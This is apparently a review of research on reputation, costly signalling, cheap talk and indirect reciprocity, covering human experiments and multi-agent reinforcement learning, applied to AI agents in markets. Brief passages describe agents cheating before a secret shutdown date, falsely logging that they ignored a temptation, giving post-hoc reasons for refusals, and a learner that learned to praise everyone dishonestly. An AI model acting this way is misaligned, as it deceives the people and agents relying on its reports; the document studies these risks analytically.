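Helping can itself be a costly signal. *Costly Signaling and Cooperation* (Gintis, Smith and Bowles, 2001) models a group in which each member can help all the others at some loss to itself. Nobody repays the help, so nobody would give it without some other reward. But each member also chooses an ally and prefers one of high quality. Quality is a hidden trait, such as hunting skill, that makes someone a better ally and also reduces what they lose by helping.

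Suppose the group has 20 members, and each time somebody chooses a member as an ally, that member gains 3. Giving costs a high-quality member 5 and a low-quality member 15. If six members are of high quality and only they give, the 20 choosers divide themselves among six givers. Each giver attracts 3.3 allies on average and earns 10, enough to cover a cost of 5 but not a cost of 15. In general, if *p* is the share of high-quality members and *s* the gain from each ally, a giver earns *s*/*p*, and this must lie between the two costs. Honest signalling therefore fails when high-quality members are either too rare or too common:

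| High-quality members | Reward for each giver | Who gains by giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 30 | Everyone, including low-quality members |
| 6 of 20 | 10 | Only high-quality members |
| 16 of 20 | 3.75 | Nobody |

The reward depends on partner choice. If the group assigned allies at random, members would gain as much from alliances whether or not they gave, so giving would be a pure loss. When members can choose, those recognised as good partners attract more allies, and the scarcer they are, the more each one attracts. But an impostor who passes for a good partner collects the same reward, which is why the signal breaks down in the first row.

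In the donation game described earlier, cooperators' payoffs depend on whether they can recognise one another. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and 20 per cent cooperators, a cooperator that meets partners at random loses 0.4 per meeting. If cooperators can recognise one another and refuse everyone else, they earn 2 per meeting, and the defectors, left with each other, earn nothing. Suppose instead that cooperators accept anyone with one helpful act on record, and defectors have imitated them 60 per cent of the time. Only 28 per cent of the acceptable partners are cooperators. If the rest defect, a cooperator still loses about 0.15 per meeting despite being free to choose its partners, because one helpful act is weak evidence that a partner will cooperate.

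In Gintis and colleagues' model, a group in which nobody signals is also stable, as long as giving requires some sacrifice from high-quality members. Signals that help nobody, such as brawling or destroying one's own property, can meet the same conditions as helpful ones. Gintis and colleagues suggest that helpful signals may have an advantage because gifts draw a larger audience and generous members may make better allies.

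The last suggestion matters for judging trustworthiness because the model's signal shows ability, not intention. A company that gives away data shows that it can afford to. The buyer still has to assume that a company that is generous in public will also be generous in private deals.

Gintis and colleagues also mention a version in which giving costs everyone the same but allies are worth more to high-quality members. This version may suit software better. Suppose every new agent must pay 5 to register. A defector that cheats once for 3 and then loses all its business is left 2 worse off, while a cooperator that expects ten deals worth 2 each expects to gain 15 after the fee. The fee works even against a defector that returns under a false identity, as long as it must pay again each time.

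The model also works only if high-quality partners stay fairly scarce. They earn more, so they multiply if their offspring inherit their quality. Imperfect inheritance can keep their numbers down in the model, but an operator can copy a successful program exactly. With perfect copying and the numbers above, the high-quality share in Gintis and colleagues' equation rises to 60 per cent, where the reward for giving only just covers its cost.

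### When free messages carry information

Even cheap talk can inform a listener if the speaker has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer with one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she always claims high ability and the employer learns nothing. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

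Often the speaker wants to exaggerate slightly. Suppose a seller's capacity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 requests an hour, and only the seller knows it. The seller would like slightly more business than it can serve well, so it wants the buyer to believe its capacity is 10 higher than it is. Exact claims cannot work here, because every seller will add 10 if the buyer believes them, and 20 if the buyer subtracts 10.

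Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that vague claims can be credible when exact ones are not. In this example, the most a seller can credibly say is whether its capacity is below or above 30. The buyer then estimates 15 or 65, the midpoint of each range. A seller whose true capacity is 20 wants the buyer to believe 30, and 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, so the seller does best by telling the truth. If sellers wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more, even this vague claim would not be credible. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

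Everyone ignoring cheap talk is also always an equilibrium, because a speaker whom nobody believes has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium implausible when both sides share a language and the speaker has nothing to gain by lying.

A promise must pass a second test, which Farrell and Rabin call self-committing: the speaker must want to keep the promise if the listener believes it. A promise to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. With the payoffs used earlier, the speaker wants its partner to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do. If the partner cooperates, the speaker earns 3 by breaking the promise and 2 by keeping it.

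In a repeated game, if another round is likely enough, an agent that promises to play tit-for-tat and expects its partner to do the same wants to keep its word. But a defector also benefits when its partner plays tit-for-tat, so it makes the same promise, and partners can't use the promise to tell cooperators from defectors. Robert Aumann argued that listeners should ignore such promises. Farrell and Rabin suspect that the promises help anyway, and they note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. Experiments can test whether language models keep promises that they would gain by breaking.

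In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows how far the speaker wants to exaggerate. A buyer dealing with a software agent may not know who owns the agent or what its instructions are, and so can't tell how much to discount its claims.

### When a stated reason is informative

A seller's claim that it refused a customer for cheating others is informative if observers can check the customer's record. The seller can then prove its claim or stay silent, but cannot successfully lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such verifiable disclosure to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published on it in 1981. Sellers with a good excuse have an incentive to prove it, so observers can hold silence against a seller if they know that a seller with a good excuse could prove it.

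If a seller proves that the buyer it refused was a known cheat, its reputation should return to where it stood before the refusal, but not rise above that. Cooperators refuse known cheats, but so do defectors that refuse everyone, so the refusal fits both types equally well. However, such a refusal could improve a bad reputation under the four leading-eight rules that almost vanished in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues.

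Giving a reason for a refusal can also commit the seller to a rule in later cases. If a seller says it refuses only cheats, observers can expect it to serve everyone else. If one customer in five is a cheat, a seller that refuses everyone has less than a 1 per cent chance of keeping to that rule with its next three customers. This works only if observers remember the rule and treat breaking it as worse than refusing without explanation. Otherwise a defector can invent a new reason each time.

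Sometimes the seller has no motive to lie. For example, a seller that must refund bad deliveries might turn down an order because its sensors don't cover the buyer's region. Both sides are better off if the buyer believes the seller. Sally is in the same situation when she wants the job that suits her.

A language model can easily write a fluent reason for either choice. It may also write the reason after making the choice, so even a true statement about the customer might not be why the agent refused. An agent also has difficulty committing to a rule if its operator runs many copies or edits their instructions, because a later copy may have no record of the rule an earlier one announced.

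### Imitating a cooperator until the end

The example at the start of this section assumed that defectors imitate cooperators 60 per cent of the time. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) let a selfish agent decide when to imitate. Cooperation would otherwise unravel from a known last round, so they let one player believe that the other might be a type that always plays tit-for-tat. A selfish player can exploit this belief by playing tit-for-tat early on and defecting as the end approaches.

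In a simplified market, a seller meets 100 buyers, one after another, and each buyer sees the seller's whole record. If a buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gains 2. If the seller keeps the money without delivering, it gains 3 and the buyer loses 1. If there is no sale, both get 0. A buyer should therefore pay if the chance of delivery is at least 1/3. One seller in 100 always delivers, and the other 99 are selfish.

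Working backwards from the last sale, we find that selfish sellers deliver every time in the first 95 sales. A single failure would gain them 3 at once, but it would also reveal them as selfish and end their business, so they would give up 2 on each of many later sales. In the last five sales, they start cheating at random and buyers become less willing to buy.

After 95 perfect deliveries, the chance that the seller is a true cooperator is still only 1 per cent, because both types have behaved identically. Only the final sales separate the types, and even if a seller has delivered every time before the last sale, the chance that it is a cooperator is just 1/3. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory with people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted the participants' behaviour well.

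The theory assumes that both sides know when the game ends. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. With software, it may be more worrying if only one side knows. An operator that has secretly set a shutdown date can have its agent cheat on the final day, while buyers still trust it fully. The theory also assumes that selfish agents stay selfish and cooperators stay cooperative, but an operator can change an agent's goal between deals.

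### Cooperating without looking at the temptation

A buyer wants to know how a seller behaves when cheating is unusually profitable, but the seller's record may contain few such occasions. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, suggest that an agent can show it is trustworthy by not finding out how much it could gain by defecting. In their example, a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper appears more trustworthy than one who first asks how long it is.

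In one model, an envelope contains the size of the temptation to defect in each round. The agent may look inside before it decides whether to cooperate. Its partner sees whether it looked and whether it cooperated, then continues or ends the relationship.

Suppose an agent and its partner each earn 1 per round by cooperating. If the agent defects, the partner loses 5, and the agent earns 2 in four rounds out of five but 12 in the fifth. If the partner continues, another round follows with a probability of 80 per cent, so lasting cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to the agent.

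An agent that looks in the envelope will defect whenever it sees 12, because 12 is more than 5. Its partner would then lose 0.2 per round on average, so the partner does better to leave as soon as it sees the agent look. Looking therefore gives the agent only one chance to defect, worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 on average. An agent that expects this leaves the envelope closed and cooperates, because 4 is less than 5. In general, cooperation without looking is an equilibrium if the relationship is worth at least the average temptation, whereas an agent that looks will cooperate every time only if the relationship is worth at least the largest temptation.

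In another equilibrium, the agent always defects and the partner always leaves. Simulated populations that started from random mixtures of strategies could settle on either outcome. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea with people.

The partner has to be able to see whether the agent looked at the temptation to defect. Hoffman and colleagues note that when people deliberate, they respond more slowly, their pupils widen and their hearts beat faster. But a program can calculate the temptation and still reply at its usual speed, or have another program do the calculation. If it produces a log claiming that it didn't look, the log is cheap talk unless somebody can verify it.

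A buyer could get around this by withholding the size of the order until the seller has committed to a price and delivery terms. The commitment is then good evidence that the seller will cooperate, unless the seller can guess the size from who is asking.

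## Experiments with people: acts, gossip and stated reasons

### Giving to those who gave

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) tested image scoring on 80 Swiss students in eight groups of ten. Milinski describes the design in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*. The students played under pseudonyms, and recipients could not repay their donors. In each of six rounds, every student saw another student's earlier choices and decided whether to pay 2 francs to give that student 4. In seven of the eight groups, the students who received money had better records on average than those who received none.

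The result fits both image scoring and simple standing, since a student who often refuses tends to look bad under either. It also doesn't show why donors gave, because every choice went on the donor's own record, so even a selfish student had a reason to give.

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes two later experiments that isolated that motive. Both combined the helping game with a public goods game, in which players may pay into a common pot that the experimenters enlarge and share equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. In the first, groups of six alternated between the two games, and contributions to the pot stayed high. After round 16 the experimenters told some groups that there would be no more helping rounds, and contributions in those groups collapsed. In the second, Semmann and colleagues gave each player in 20 groups two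 pseudonyms, one for both games and one for the public goods game only. Players contributed much more under the pseudonym they also used in the helping game, where others could hold a low contribution against them.

### Excusing a justified refusal

In 2001 Milinski and colleagues tested whether people excuse justified defection. Each group had six ordinary players and a seventh secretly instructed to refuse every request. Players using image scoring would penalise donors who refused this seventh player, while players using standing would not. Over 16 rounds in 23 groups, other players penalised these donors almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The donors seemed to expect this, because they compensated by refusing other people less often. Showing players second-order information as well as the bare record had no obvious effect.

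Milinski suggests that standing requires too much information. To judge whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know whether the person who was denied help had earlier refused somebody else, whether that refusal was justified, and so on. If one of these facts is missing, the observer may be unable to judge, whereas a long record of helping still looks good with a few entries missing. But the players in this experiment had watched every interaction, so the explanation works only if they brought a habit from everyday life into the laboratory.

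Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, got a different answer by making context easier to use. They put 160 people in groups of ten for 100 rounds, in which a donor could pay 200 points to give a recipient 250. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions, and in 12 of the 16 groups they could click on one to see what the recipient had known when making it. They did so in about a third of cases. Refusals drew 62.5 per cent of these requests when the information was free and 87.5 per cent when it cost 5 points. Donors tended to help recipients who had refused a defector and to turn away those who had refused a cooperator.

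Even so, the most common strategy considered only whether recipients had helped or refused in the past. People who used it helped 4 per cent of recipients who had refused three times and 81 per cent of those who had helped three times. Average helping was 48 per cent without the extra information, 51 per cent when donors had to pay for it and 60 per cent when it was free, but these differences could be due to chance. Among those who used context, only one person clearly took into account whom a recipient had helped, which is what separates stern judging from simple standing.

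Swakman and colleagues think that people in earlier experiments may have had too much information to process. If so, both results could be right, because people might judge others by their past actions alone when the context is hard to follow, while some would excuse a justified refusal when they can see the reason with one click.

### Reports in place of observation

Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007), in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, tested how well gossip replaces a record of past decisions. In groups of nine, 126 first-semester biology students could pay €1.25 to give another player €2. In some rounds, a student saw six past decisions by another player and wrote a comment of at most 50 characters. A later donor then saw either the decisions or the comment. Players who had helped more often got more positive comments, but the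 comments only partly replaced the record, because donors who read them treated generous and selfish players much more alike than donors who saw the decisions did.

In *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008) repeated the comparison with 132 students and added a condition with three comments by different writers. The table shows the share of donors who helped, read from the straight lines fitted to each study's data. The columns show how many times the recipient had helped in six decisions.

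| What the donor saw | Helped once | Helped 3 times | Helped 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007: the record | 36% | 53% | 79% |
| 2007: one comment | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| 2008: the record | 37% | 55% | 80% |
| 2008: one comment | 26% | 45% | 75% |
| 2008: three comments | 16% | 43% | 84% |

Sommerfeld and colleagues think a single comment worked so much better in the 2008 experiment than in the 2007 one because every writer had seen the whole record and readers knew it. In 2007, some comments were based on only two decisions, and readers couldn't tell which comments these were.

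More surprisingly, donors distinguished more sharply between cooperative and uncooperative recipients when they read three comments than when they saw the record itself. According to Sommerfeld and colleagues, the recipient's conduct accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in helping when donors read three comments, and for 46 per cent when they saw the record. Both percentages are based on averages over six groups of donors, some of them small, and individual choices were much less predictable than those averages.

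The 2007 experiment also tested whether gossip influences donors who can already see the facts. Donors saw six real decisions and a comment presented as another player's description of them, though the experimenters had chosen the comment in advance. Sommerfeld's doctoral thesis, *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View* (2008), which includes the study, reports that 62 per cent of donors helped when they saw the record alone. Adding a positive comment such as "generous player!" raised this to 75 per cent, and adding a negative one such as "nasty miser" lowered it to 50 per cent. Although the comment added no facts, 44 per cent of donors changed their decision between seeing the record alone and seeing it with a comment, and about four in five of these changes were in the direction the comment suggested.

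When donors read gossip about a recipient, being told that its author was generous or mean also made no significant difference. Disagreement from others did limit the influence of one comment. In the 2008 study, 32 per cent helped after two negative comments and one positive, and 71 per cent after two positive and one negative.

No writer in either experiment stood to gain by lying, as Sommerfeld and colleagues acknowledge. A seller who can write about its competitors could gain by lying about them. A 2022 study, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, reached the conclusion given in its title.

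### Whether a good record predicts honesty elsewhere

The 2008 study ended with a trust game. A sender got €6 and could pass on any part of it, the experimenters tripled that part, and the recipient decided how much to send back. Nobody would later learn what the recipients did, so they had no reputation to protect. On average they returned about 29 per cent of the tripled money. That was roughly 87 cents for every euro sent, so trusting a random recipient lost money.

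Recipients returned more if they had helped more often earlier. The reported statistics imply a correlation of about 0.28, so past helping accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in how much people returned. This is weak evidence about disposition. Senders sent more to recipients whose gossip they rated more highly.

### Punishing a wrongdoer

A bystander who pays to punish somebody else's wrongdoing might be showing that they would not cheat themselves. Jordan and colleagues tested this in 2016 and reported that people trusted punishers more than bystanders who did nothing, and that the punishers were more trustworthy.

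Later work suggests that helping is a better signal than punishing. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, people spent more on both punishing and helping when a possible partner was watching, but the increase was larger for helping, and observers' preference for helpers was stronger than their preference for punishers. In *Why we don't always punish*, 82 per cent of participants preferred a third party who had compensated the victim. Punishers in that study were more attractive as partners when they had acted for somebody else than when they were the victim. Milinski reports that punishing did not improve a person's reputation in the experiments he reviews, even when the target was a defector.

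The trouble may be that people punish for many reasons, including spite and profit. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid third parties to punish, and the people they punished then contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that the payment undermines what punishment communicates about the punisher's motives and the group's norms. A marketplace that rewards agents for penalising cheats could have the same problem.

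Punishment can still support cooperation even if it isn't a good signal. *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009) found that generosity toward strangers paid off only when people could also punish the unhelpful.

### Helping without checking the cost

Jordan and colleagues' other experiments of 2016 tested the idea that people show they are trustworthy by helping without first checking the cost to themselves. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) repeated the test online and extended it to punishment. It confirmed that helpers who did not check the cost were more trustworthy than those who did, but the evidence on whether observers trusted them more was mixed.

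Punishers who had not checked the cost were no more trustworthy than those who had; the difference appeared only among people who decided against punishing. Engeler and Raihani also expected punishers who first considered the effect on the target to seem more trustworthy, because such care might rule out a rash or spiteful motive, but those results were mixed. The signal therefore seems to work for only one kind of act, and even then observers may overlook it.

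### Reasons for a moral judgement

By contrast, when observers judge people by their moral reasons, they rely on a cue that may be uninformative. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) found that people put more trust in someone who says it is wrong to harm one person to save many than in someone who says the better outcome justifies the harm. Philosophers call the first judgement deontological, because it follows a rule, and the second consequentialist.

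Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) ran four further studies with 2,086 people in *The costs of being consequentialist*. They tested two parts of consequentialism separately, the willingness to harm one person for the sake of others and the belief that everybody's well-being counts equally. People clearly preferred partners who rejected the harm. They also preferred partners who were not impartial in whom they helped, but less strongly.

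That trust may be misplaced. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, participants playing a trust game for real money expected people who had judged by the rule to be more trustworthy, but these people were not. An earlier study with hypothetical money found the same result. But in that study's four-player public goods game, people who judged by rules cooperated more, as participants expected. If deontological judgements predict any conduct, they may predict how much people contribute to a group better than they predict how honestly people treat one partner.

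*Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) reports that people do not always place more trust in those who judge by rules than in those who judge by outcomes. It notes that earlier studies used only a few dilemmas, and it varies features of the situation, such as whether the harm was fatal. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* reports that people see those who judge by rules as warm and those who judge by outcomes as competent. A person choosing a surgeon might reasonably weigh warmth and competence differently from a person choosing a friend.

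A life-and-death dilemma also differs greatly from a seller explaining why it turned a customer down. Swakman and colleagues studied a closer case, but their donors read the reason in a reliable record, so they did not have to trust the recipient's own account. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, a mathematical model from July 2026, suggests why people might discount the seller's explanation. When observers can't tell whether an excuse is genuine, they may do better to demand a costly act even from people who offer an excuse.

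### What carries over to artificial agents

The findings about incentives are the most likely to apply to AI agents. People contributed less once their reputations stopped mattering, and an agent built to maximise its earnings has the same reason to do so. The findings about disposition are harder to apply, because the link between helping in one game and honesty in another was found in people, whose characters are fairly stable, and a program's need not be.

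The experimenters also controlled participants' identities, so nobody could abandon a pseudonym with a bad reputation or write several comments under different names. Three comments were more useful than one because three people had written them. If one operator controls all three accounts, the majority view is only that operator's opinion.

Receivers in trust games tend to show a genuine smile, which is hard to produce at will, when they have decided to return money and the stakes are high. Some theorists hold that such emotions help cooperators find one another. But the title of *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that people could not identify defectors in conversation, so the facial cues that artificial agents lack may be an unreliable guide even for people.

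The loss of shared norms is more serious. Even among students on the same course, the writer's own rating of a comment accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in readers' ratings in 2007, and 20 per cent in 2008. Agents from different developers may disagree more about what "uncooperative" means. They could avoid much of this problem by passing on the record itself, for example that a seller delivered four of six orders.

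Unlike the students, a software agent with complete logs could trace a refusal back through every earlier refusal that bears on it, so it would have less reason than a person to rely on the bare record.

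## Simulations: agents that learn by trial and error

The theoretical models described earlier gave agents strategies and tested which ones would last, while simulations with learning agents test whether agents would find those strategies by themselves. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that led to higher total rewards. Its policy is its current rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. In Q-learning, one of the simplest versions, the agent keeps a table that estimates the long-term reward for each action in each situation, such as helping a partner with a bad reputation. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it just took a small step toward the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for its best action in the next situation. It also sometimes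 acts at random to keep testing alternatives.

### Why independent learners stop helping

As with the self-interested seller earlier, an agent gains from helping only if a good reputation raises its chance of receiving help by more than *c*/*b*. Call this increase *d*. At the start of training everyone acts at random, so *d* is 0 and each learner finds that refusing to help earns it 1 more. The learners stop helping before they can discover that reputations could matter, and once nobody helps, a good reputation has no effect.

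Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a good assessment rule doesn't prevent this. They put ten Q-learners under stern judging, with a central authority assigning reputations, and ran 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, the learners did hardly any better than under a rule that called everyone bad. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40 per cent. Models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict roughly 70 per cent for a population of this size when the benefit is five times the cost.

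The learners' tables may have made the task harder. Anastassacos and colleagues describe a learner's situation by its partner's reputation but not its own. Helping improves the learner's own reputation but doesn't change its next partner's, so the "next situation" part of the update is the same whether it helped or refused. The table can therefore reflect the value of a good reputation only indirectly, through the better treatment that a habitual helper receives.

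Their first remedy was to seed the population with fixed agents that always help partners with good reputations and refuse the rest. Cooperation jumped once these agents made up 20 per cent of the population, which the threshold for *d* may explain. If the other learners ignore reputations, *d* equals the chance of meeting a seeded agent, and at a ratio of 5 it has to exceed 1/5. In a population of ten, that chance is 1/9 for a learner if there is one seeded agent, which is too low, and 2/9 if there are two, which is just above the threshold.

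The second remedy, introspection, adds to the agent's real payoff what it would earn by playing against a copy of itself. Two copies that help each other earn *b* − *c* each and two that refuse earn 0, so helping is rewarding whatever the rest of the population does. Cooperation rose to 75 per cent at most, because the learners did not agree on what the labels meant. Some helped partners labelled "good" and others helped partners labelled "bad", and either convention works only if everyone shares it. Adding only 5 per cent seeded agents raised cooperation to at least 90 per cent.

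### Learning to act and to judge at once

In those experiments, the central authority did not have to learn how to judge. Anastassacos and colleagues then removed it and had a randomly chosen third agent judge each encounter. Judges received no reward for judging, so they could learn only from the weak effect of their verdicts on their own later payoffs. Verdicts affect payoffs only if agents act on them, but agents benefit from acting on them only if the verdicts carry information.

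Without help, the learners again ended up defecting. Seeding half the population produced only 30 per cent cooperation among the rest. Combining this seeding with introspection produced 80 per cent cooperation, and the judges settled on image scoring about three times in four, although stern judging was also available. Image scoring is probably easier to learn because the judge can ignore the recipient's label, which is uninformative early in training.

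Two other early studies kept the value of reputation fixed and studied the effects. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Reputation and Cooperation in Human Groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) gave agents a built-in desire for a good reputation in a spatial game where a group has to maintain a shared resource. Both the agents and groups of people given the same task learned to take turns at the work. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) divided learners into two groups and used assessment rules that could treat dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups. Some rules led to cooperation that favoured one group, so a high overall rate of cooperation can hide unfairness.

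### Building reputation into the reward

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LR2, a method in which agents learn to judge one another without any seeded agents. 400 agents sit on a grid and play the prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. Two neighbours each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets *T*, which is more than 1, and the other gets *S*, which is negative. Each agent has one neural network to choose whether to cooperate and another to score its neighbours from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation is a running average of the scores it receives.

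Reputation then changes what the agent learns from. If *r* is its payoff and *P* its reputation, training uses the reward

β*r* + (1 − β)*P**r*.

With β = 0.6 and *T* = 1.3, a defector with a reputation of 0 gets 0.78 for exploiting a cooperator, while a cooperator with a reputation of 1 gets the full 1 for mutual cooperation. Past help therefore raises the learner's reward as soon as the neighbours' scores arrive, so the learner doesn't have to trace its benefit through a long chain of later encounters.

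The scoring network has a separate reward, which is how much better or worse the agent does with each neighbour than its average over all of them, minus a penalty for disagreeing with other agents' scores. Taken literally, the published formula adds these differences up over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the method presumably uses them one neighbour at a time. The agents first update how they act, then play again, and each scoring network learns from how its scores changed the neighbours' behaviour.

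With *T* = 1.3 and *S* = −0.3, LR2 agents cooperated 98 per cent of the time. Agents that could see reputations but whose rewards did not depend on them did not cooperate at all, and neither did agents without reputations. In a milder dilemma, with *T* = 1.1 and *S* = −0.1, agents that only saw reputations cooperated 95 per cent of the time.

Most of the effect in the harder game therefore comes from the altered reward. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) object that LR2 assumes what it is meant to demonstrate, because it makes a good reputation valuable by definition. They also report that the published code by default adds four times the reputation to the payoff instead of using the formula above. With *T* = 1.3, an agent surrounded by cooperators earns 5.2 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, so a bonus of up to 4 easily outweighs the extra 1.2 from defecting.

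Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point to a different flaw. A cooperator that meets a defector gets a negative payoff, and the formula makes that loss larger when the cooperator has a better reputation. With *S* = −0.33 and β = 0.6, the cooperator loses 0.33 if its reputation is perfect and about 0.2 if its reputation is 0.

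Ren and colleagues also tested rules supplied in advance. The table shows the share of agents cooperating as the temptation to defect grows.

| Assessment rule | *T* = 1.30 | *T* = 1.33 | *T* = 1.35 | *T* = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (LR2) | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Shunning | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

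The paper concludes that LR2 consistently outperforms the supplied rules, but simple standing did better in the two hardest games. LR2's results are within a few points of image scoring's throughout, which suggests that the agents learned something close to it. The choice of β made more difference than the choice between LR2 and image scoring. At *T* = 1.37, lowering β from 0.6 to 0.5 raised cooperation from 15 to 92 per cent.

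### A rule learned from payoffs alone

Song and colleagues' method, COOPER, leaves the reward unchanged, so agents learn only from what they earn in the game. Each of ten agents keeps a private score from −1 to 1 for every other agent. Before an encounter, one network combines the agent's own scores with those its neighbours share as gossip. A second network uses the result to choose whether to help. After the encounter, a third network revises the partner's score based on the pair's last two meetings.

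The judging networks receive no separate reward. When a choice leads to better payoffs than the agent expected, training makes that choice more likely, and the same correction passes back from the acting network into the two networks that produced the score. Training therefore favours judgments that help the agent making them get higher payoffs. Credit for past help comes from the total of later payoffs, which also includes the effects of everything else in the meantime. Oddly, the acting network trains on the score as revised after the encounter, which reflects choices the agent could not have known about when it acted.

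A single COOPER agent did well among fixed strategies. In one test, the other nine agents refused to help anyone whose reputation was below a threshold, and on their own they would have settled into defection. The COOPER agent helped them until its own reputation passed the threshold, and they began helping it and then one another. In a mixed population, it reliably helped agents that helped conditionally and was slightly less generous to two that helped unconditionally, since refusing them did not change their behaviour.

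When all ten agents were learners, with *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, they cooperated about 73 per cent of the time on a network with a few well-connected hubs. Cooperation fell without the gossip network, and it never emerged without the network that learns from direct encounters. Cooperation was 73 per cent when all scores began at 0 but 38 per cent when they all began at 1.

The rule these agents learned looks nothing like the leading eight. When every agent was connected to every other, an agent lowered its opinion of a partner by about 1 after helping it and raised it by about 1 after refusing. It helped partners with scores above −0.3 and refused those below −0.6. Two such agents therefore alternate between helping each other in one round and refusing in the next. A partner's score depends more on whether the agent last helped it than on how the partner behaved.

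Song and colleagues argue that this pattern is an equilibrium, using a simplified case in which two agents, A and B, both move in each round. They check what happens if B defects once and then returns to the rule. The last column adds a case they do not work through.

| B's payoff | Both follow the rule | B defects once | B always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Round 2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
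| Total | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

After two rounds A's opinion of B is back at 0 in every column, so A helps again and the cycle repeats. Defecting once gains B nothing, but defecting every time earns it two and a half times as much as following the rule. The simplified case leaves out gossip and the effect of an agent's own reputation. These might protect the full population, but the argument as given does not show that the learned rule can resist a defector.

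### Tracing an act through other agents

LR2 and COOPER estimate the value of an action from the rewards that followed it. Lin and colleagues instead calculate how a small change in an agent's behavior would affect its later income, by tracing the effect through the other agents' opinions.

Suppose a donor can give any amount from 0 to 1, and each extra unit it gives raises the recipient's report about the donor by 0.8. If the donor's reputation is the average of four reports, it rises by 0.2. If a future partner gives 1.5 units more for each extra point of reputation, the donor receives 0.3 more. With *b* = 3, that is worth 0.9, less than the 1 the donor gives up. If two future partners see the same reputation, the gain is 1.8 and giving is worthwhile. The full calculation adds up all the ways that giving increases what the donor later receives, including those that pass through several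 other agents first.

The calculation requires knowing how other agents respond, which a real agent cannot look up. The learner therefore works in three steps:

1. It plays against the others and records their public actions and reports.
2. It fits a private model of each agent, which predicts how much that agent gives to partners with different reputations and what it reports about donors.
3. It replays the encounters with these models in place of the real agents, calculates how its own total payoff would change, and adjusts its behaviour in the direction that increases it.

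After each act the recipient issues the report, so the learner also learns how to report on others. Its only reward for a report is the effect on its own later income, which does not always favour honesty. When the other agents simply gave more to those with better reputations, the learner came to praise everyone, whatever they had done, because higher reputations all round led to more generous treatment. It learned to report roughly what the donor had given when the others followed simple standing or stern judging.

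The main test placed one learner with two agents whose strategies were fixed, one of which always defected. The other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high, so the learner had to give it good reports as well as choose its own gifts well. The learner reached 99 per cent of the reference payoff for full cooperation. Standard methods reached 69 to 80 per cent and treated every partner alike. Lin and colleagues also tested LR2, which failed in the same way. However, LR2 was designed to influence neighbours that are also learning, and the other agents in this test were not.

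The result was weaker when no pair met again in the same role. Reputation matters most in this case, because a donor cannot hope for repayment from the same partner. The payoff fell to 79 per cent of the reference. The learner still chose sensibly whom to help, but it gave every donor the same report. An honest report about a stranger mostly benefits others, and its indirect effect on the reporter had become too weak to learn from.

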